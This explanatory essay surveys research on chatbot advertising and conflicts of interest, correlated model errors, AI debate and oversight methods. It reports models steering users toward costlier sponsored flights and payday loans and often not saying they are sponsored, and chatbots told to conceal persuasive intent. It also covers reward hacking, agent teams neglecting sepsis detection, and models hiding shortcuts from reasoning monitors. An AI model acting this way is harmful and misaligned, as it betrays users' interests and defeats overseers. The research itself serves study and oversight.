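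*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared what the main companies officially said about advertising as of May. Microsoft put ads below Copilot's answers. Google put them above and below its AI summaries, and in some countries inside them. Perplexity sold products through its service but said advertisers could not pay to appear in the listings. Anthropic said Claude would carry no ads and advertisers would not influence its answers. Qiu and Mei knew of no company that openly auctioned space within the text of an answer.

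The separation between ads and answers may be weakening. In September OpenAI began testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors. The advertiser has an obvious interest in having this chatbot recommend its products, and the user may have come straight from a chatbot that wasn't sponsored.

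### Flights at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when the company running them has a sponsor. They had 23 models, all from 2025 or earlier, act as a travel assistant on a booking site. The site's standing instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines that paid it a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar unsponsored one at about half the price.

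Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The Zurich dentists did the opposite and recommended more unnecessary fillings when the patient looked poorer.

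In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but on average, in 65% of the cases where the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't say that it was sponsored. Checking the facts in these replies would not have revealed the conflict to the user.

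It is debatable how much of this is disloyalty by the model. A booking site may tell its staff to promote its partners, and most human clerks would probably comply. Wu and colleagues reply that their instruction was only a suggestion, so a model's response shows how it weighs the user's interests against the company's by default. Either way, the user who takes the advice pays hundreds of dollars more for much the same flight.

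A company that wants its chatbot to serve customers can't rely on telling it to. When the researchers changed the instructions to consider only the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

### What a user can ask for

Users can do better by adding a short request of their own. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added one of four requests to the user's message.

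| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

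Despite the paper's title, the table may not account for most of the effect. The last request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without a table. A traveller choosing on price can give the model a rule that leaves it no room to favour the sponsor, but someone looking for a good novel or surgeon has no such rule.

The original rate of 46.9% is also less certain than the table suggests. Maier and colleagues used other language models to classify the replies, and two alternative classifiers put the rate at 65% and 71%. The rate after the table request stayed below 2% with all three.

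The researchers doubt that such requests can stop models from steering people in financial distress toward payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest. They told the same 12 models to promote payday lenders and had the user describe money troubles. The ten downloadable models mentioned the lenders or their loans in 96% of replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers counted these replies with a simple word search, which would also count warnings against the loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare. They did not test the table request here, but they argue that a person in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, so the developer has to train the model not to recommend the loans.

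### Choosing a book with a chatbot

Wu's study measured recommendations but had no real customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people follow such advice. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly chose one in five books to be sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the rest.

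Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed and discussed books. One group's chatbot put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. In the other three groups, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
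|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that actually were, and the reported figure is the average across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, which was most participants. Only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 15% of those who used the secretive one.

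Putting sponsored books first made little difference, so nearly all of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. It described sponsored books more warmly and at greater length, and tied them to what the participant had said. It also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. It rarely made outright false claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives in these ways. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot adapted its tactics to each conversation, but it suggests that checking the claims about the sponsored book would not have protected people much.

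The warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because the standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, most people who knew that the chatbot was promoting some books chose one of them.

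Whether the persuasion hurt anyone is less clear. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, and participants did not expect to pay for their choice. Afterwards they could swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were not significant. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real enthusiasm. It may also just mean that the books were about equally good. A chatbot as persuasive about the flights in Wu's experiment would have cost people a lot more.

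### Quoting the chatbot's instructions

A second experiment found that disclosure can work if it reveals more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers chose 60 policies on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade. They instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

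One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label, before and during the conversation, saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it should argue for, the way it should argue, and the requirement that it conceal its aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

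| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed because people already knew the information on it. In every group, at least 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The quoted instructions were new to participants, and those who read them argued back more and thought the conversation more manipulative, though they did not get noticeably angrier.

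The label followed the logic of current European law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe the rule as requiring disclosure of what the system is, but not of what it is trying to do. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an ad to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data to target people, to explain how.

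Halving a chatbot's influence does not always help the people it talks to. If the chatbot's facts were accurate, some participants may have dismissed good evidence because they disliked the campaign's methods. Disclosure can do similar harm when a conflicted human advisor is right.

### Why one disclosure worked better

The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. The warning in the bookshop told people that the chatbot would promote some books, and the labels showed which ones, but neither revealed how it would promote them. A shopper could notice the label on one book and still believe the chatbot's lukewarm description of another. But someone who has read an instruction to conceal the goal has reason to doubt everything the chatbot writes.

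People may also find it easier to resist persuasion about policy than about products, because most already have some view on policy and can keep it. A reader who knows none of the books on offer has to choose one using only the chatbot's descriptions. The clients in the coin-jar experiments were in a similar position, and they too discounted conflicted advice by less than they should have.

How the researchers measured persuasion could explain part of the gap. People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them may not want to admit that it changed their minds, but they can choose a book without admitting this. An experiment that quoted the sales instructions to people in the bookshop would help separate these explanations.

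Neither experiment tested how a chatbot might respond to disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about what each participant had read, so it could not argue harder to compensate. In the bookshop, the chatbot's tactics hardly changed when the books carried labels, though it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Human advisors in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosure, and a company could instruct its chatbot to do the same.

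### Models in the cheap-talk game

On their own, language models do not seem to compensate in this way. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight of them in the advisor's role in the cheap-talk game. They gave each model the true state, its own bias and the rule for scoring its payoff, and collected 39,569 messages from the models to the client.

In theory, a biased advisor can convey only a rough range for the true state. The models instead reported the state plus their bias, so a client who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the exact state. On a scale where 1 means the messages fully reveal the state, the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12. The most informative outcome the theory allows at that bias scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

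This naive exaggeration left the models better off too. At a bias of 0.12, they typically lost about 0.016, while a strategic advisor loses 0.050. But each model sent only one message per game and never faced a client who discounted its advice, so it had no reason to exaggerate further.

The models can play more strategically. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory predicts, those that reason at length before answering named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model, while the others almost never did.

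Concluding from this game that AI advisors are honest by nature would be risky, because the payoff was only a rule in the instructions and nothing happened to a model that earned less. An advisor trained on its payoff may behave differently. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite work by Condorelli and others (2024) in which advisors that learned by trial and error revealed less as their bias grew.

The flight experiments also suggest that today's models respond more to a company's instructions than to its revenue. When Maier and colleagues raised the booking site's commission from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight at most seven percentage points more often. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The chatbots in the bookshop hid their intent because their instructions told them to. So for now, outsiders who can see a company's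 instructions can probably predict its chatbot's behaviour better from those than from the company's revenue.

### A duty of loyalty for AI companies

Some lawyers and researchers want to go beyond disclosure and make AI companies fiduciaries, as American law does with investment advisers. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), proposes this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking a trip. The duty would fall on the company that trains the model and the company that offers it to the public, rather than on the software, which is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

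The companies would owe the duty to the user, but only within the task that the user had delegated. They would have to:

- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent;
- keep the agent from steering users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- use data from the task only to carry it out, unless the user agrees to something else;
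- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think that courts are unlikely to impose this duty on their own, because under the existing law of agency, the client is supposed to control the agent directly. They want Congress to legislate, starting with health care and finance. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill that would require providers of AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and would forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense. The bill was still a discussion draft in August.

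A duty limited to delegated tasks would cover a chatbot that books an expensive flight for the user, but might not cover one that only persuades the user to book it. American retirement law has a similar gap for one-off rollover advice.

The duty of loyalty proposed in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) would cover such conversations. Companies would take on this duty when they design a chatbot to come across as a trusted advisor. If a chatbot's owner takes money from payday lenders, the chatbot would have to disclose this when a user asks about small-business loans. If a conflict is serious enough, the chatbot might have to decline to answer.

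Critics may object that a chatbot is a tool, and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson replies that the duty can bind the companies that make and run it. A harder objection is that a chatbot with a duty to protect its users might start to overrule them. Erickson answers that it should still give an adult information about vaping, for example, with a warning about the risks. That seems reasonable, but courts would have to decide what is in a user's best interest on any subject the user might raise, which is much harder than comparing the charges on two annuities.

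### How to show that a company broke the duty

Users will rarely know that they have a complaint. Someone whose agent booked an expensive partner hotel may never see the cheaper one, and the loss may be too small to sue over. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore do not want to rely on private lawsuits. They would also require companies to report incidents in which an agent caused financial damage or seriously departed from a user's instructions, though this would help only with steering that somebody had noticed.

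In one respect, though, it is easier to prove a chatbot's disloyalty than a broker's. Nobody can find out what a broker would have recommended to the same client on the same day without the commission. An investigator can put the same question to a chatbot hundreds of times, with and without the sponsor's instructions. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in just this way:

influence = chance of recommending the product with the sponsorship − chance without it.

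If a chatbot recommends a hotel in 5% of conversations without the sponsorship and in 15% with it, two hundred runs of each version would usually be enough to tell that difference from chance. The investigator would still have to show that the hotel was worse for the user, since the duty forbids steering only when it harms the user.

This test requires the company's cooperation or a court order, because only the company has the exact model and its instructions. Disclosure also depends on the company, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company could misreport its chatbot's purpose. They want statements of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

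Even full access might not be enough if the bias came from training. In all of these experiments, a person had written the motive into the chatbot's instructions, so the researchers could disclose it truthfully, or remove it and run the chatbot again. OpenAI traced the flattery of its April 2025 model largely to changes in training, so a card quoting the model's instructions would not have revealed the cause. An investigator who suspects that training has made a model favour one hotel chain can swap the names of two hotels and see whether the model still recommends the same name, but an investigator with no idea what the model favours would not know what to swap.

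## Using one AI to check another

A user who suspects that a sponsor has influenced a chatbot's advice can ask another chatbot. If a different company runs the second one, it may well recommend, for example, a cheaper flight than the sponsor's. Asking a second chatbot helps less with ordinary mistakes, because language models often make the same ones.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. They picked the same one 60% of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

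Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also beat chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that models which all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will look alike even if they are otherwise independent. A comparison with people is therefore useful. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven makers judge how one sentence related to another, for example whether it contradicted it. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. By a standard formula, n advisors whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth

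n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. The corresponding figure for the people was 5.8. This comparison flatters people, since a mistake that most of them shared would count as the right answer. Still, the models' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

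More capable models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are ones other models also make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found this trend among 130 models, and it seems to have continued. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had newer models pick the better answer in 400 pairs where the right choice was known.

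| Panel | Average accuracy of one model | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent models | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small downloadable models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small and six leading models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Adding small models to the leading ones gave the most independent evidence, but the small models were wrong so often that the mixed panel's vote was less accurate than the three leading models' vote.

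An AI checker may also approve answers containing mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had models mark each other's work and found that they gave higher marks to models whose errors were similar to their own. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

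### What a second chatbot adds

Suppose that two chatbots are each wrong on 8% of yes-or-no questions and that their errors have a correlation of 0.56, roughly as in the panel of three leading models. The second chatbot is then wrong on about 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, by the formula for two doctors who share mistakes. When the two chatbots agree, their answer is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 8% for one chatbot alone. If their errors were independent, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

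A user learns more from disagreement than from agreement. These two chatbots disagree on 6% or 7% of questions, and the first is wrong on half of those. A user who looked into every disagreement would catch about 40% of the first chatbot's mistakes.

Users may trust agreement between AIs more than they should. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people were more likely to accept a chatbot's correct answer when another AI source confirmed it. This made them more accurate, but two chatbots that agreed on a wrong answer would presumably be just as convincing.

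Asking more chatbots does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. But the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested, from 21 makers, missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems.

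A checker is more useful if it consults something other than its own training. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises doctors to be reassured by a second AI's agreement only if that AI has gone back to the source material and contributed something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim.

### Why models share mistakes

Researchers have several plausible explanations for why models make the same errors, but do not know how much each contributes. Models learn from much of the same public text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that they repeat factual errors in it. Two models with the same maker or basic design also agree more often when both are wrong, by two to eight percentage points in Kim's data.

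Models from different companies can have common origins. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies build on common models, train new models on the output of existing ones, and test them on the same benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

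In a small test, Hossain and colleagues found no sign that training models to match people's preferences makes them more alike. They trained three small models to judge answers, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

Someone who wants an independent checker could measure how similar models' writing is instead of relying on brand names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with file compression, since two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Among 38 models, the pairs whose writing shared the fewest patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that shared the most. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The compression measure predicts shared mistakes only roughly, so comparing the models' errors on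 questions with known answers is safer.

### Teams of AI agents that check less

Doctors in the second-opinion programmes seem to have become more careful because a colleague would look at their decisions, but AI agents that work in teams can become less careful. In Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), *Aligning AI Teams*, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Each treatment cost $4,000, so the program could not do both, and the agents had to decide which goal to put first.

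Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others that ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one to five points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent.

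Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it. Together, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though they explained the gap in the news task less well. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with the ability to change any part of it.

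The study tested only Anthropic's models, and its tasks involved building software and writing proposals, not advising a client. But a company that splits advice among several agents could run into the same problem if each checks only its own part.

### How AI debate is supposed to work

An AI reviewer may have no particular reason to look for faults. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to give it one by training AI systems on a game:

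1. Two debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes winning arguments more likely.

The debaters can be copies of one model. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, because it has learned to give answers that would survive one.

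Suppose someone asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow just the one line of argument that the debaters considered decisive, without having to think of the passport or compare every possible destination.

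In principle, a debate can settle questions that are far too big for the judge to answer alone. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must then say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 rounds of halving, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

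Irving and colleagues express this in terms of computational complexity. A judge who can only check one advisor's answer can handle problems whose solutions are quick to verify, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could handle everything in PSPACE, a probably much larger class containing all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

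Real debaters are not perfect, so the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Like opposing lawyers, each debater gains by exposing the other's falsehoods, but it can expose only those it recognises. Two copies of one model have the same blind spots, so a mistake they both make may never come up.

### Debates before human and AI judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped the judges more than a single advisor did, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. But more capable single advisors made judges less accurate, according to a summary of the results in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

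In the comparison, the single advisor had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this is probably a weak baseline. In its tests with AI judges, debate beat the single advisor, but when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

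Two later studies measured what judges believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights.

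| Judges and topic | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| People, science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 85% → 90% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85% → 79% | – |

Debate clearly helped people, but those who judged the science questions were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI judges' results were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In both studies, the single advisor again argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

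*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made a fairer comparison by letting the single advisor defend its own answer. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a critic first said whether it agreed with the answer and argued its case. Debate improved the judgments in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

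In the other two pairings, debate did no better than the single advisor. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish that these were the reasons. Where debate did help, almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added no measurable benefit. A single independent critique may therefore be enough, at least for answers that a judge can test.

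True claims don't seem to be much more persuasive than false ones when the judge can't check anything. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were equally good at persuading unsure listeners of true and false claims. Nobody argued the other side in those conversations, so an opponent might have helped. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges in debates tended to side with the debater whose argument appealed to a common bias.

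Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted to train models with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tried this with a weaker AI model as the judge. Compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's scores, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task well. In another experiment, cited by Carro and colleagues, debate training made answers more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

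### Arguments too long to judge

A flawed argument can have so many steps that neither debater can find the mistake, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but if he challenges a step at random, it will hold up 99 times out of 100, and the judge will then probably side with Alice.

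*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the rules so that Bob estimates how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to find the wrong one. In the example, he could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is then only 37%, so the judge has good reason to doubt the conclusion. To win, Alice has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the mistake is either. The paper's mathematical guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these estimates, and many long, honest arguments may not meet that condition.

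A working debate procedure would be only part of a case for trusting an AI system. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025), developers would also have to show that the system has become good at debating, that success in debates means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors.

### Questioning the same model again

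An examiner can give a model the same case twice, changing one detail such as the user's income, and compare the advice. This works because a model can start every conversation with no memory of the last. A human expert would remember the patient, so Gottschalk and colleagues needed 180 dentists to learn how a patient's clothes affected the advice.

Like swapping the names of two hotels, this tests only for a bias the examiner already suspects. It also misses any mistake that is the same in every version of the question.

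Asking an AI exactly the same question many times shows how much its answer varies by chance, but not whether the answer is right. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Gujarat's back-checks were more informative because the second team took a new measurement at the factory.

An examiner can also question copies of a model separately, as police do with suspects. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a debate in which Bob can question a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. The copy does not know what Alice went on to say, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. If Alice's argument depends on using a word in two senses, the copy's answer may expose this.

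Copies of a model that give the same account may still be wrong. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), models wrote true and false statements about films and books, and later had to say which were true. A model can pass this test with a consistent but mistaken idea of the film or book.

### Looking for motives inside a model

Developers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it works to try to tell whether it treats a statement as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that common methods of this kind were unreliable and sometimes did worse than asking the model. One reason is that these methods classify every statement as true or false, but the models also had a third kind of internal signal that matched neither. Even a method that detected every lie would miss a chatbot that sells the more expensive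 flight using only true statements.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of whether investigators could find a model's hidden goal. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then gave it to four teams who were not told its goal. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team, like most clients, could only converse with the model, and did not find it.

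The successful teams also had help they might not get in practice. The researchers had planted the goal partly through documents describing the flaws, so the training data contained clues. A bias that arises by accident, as GPT-4o's flattery did, may not be described in the training data.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of a motive. How much it reveals depends on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Monitoring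 Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same effect in a deliberate experiment at OpenAI, where a model penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A client who relies on an AI advisor's written reasoning has to trust that the developer has not applied such penalties.
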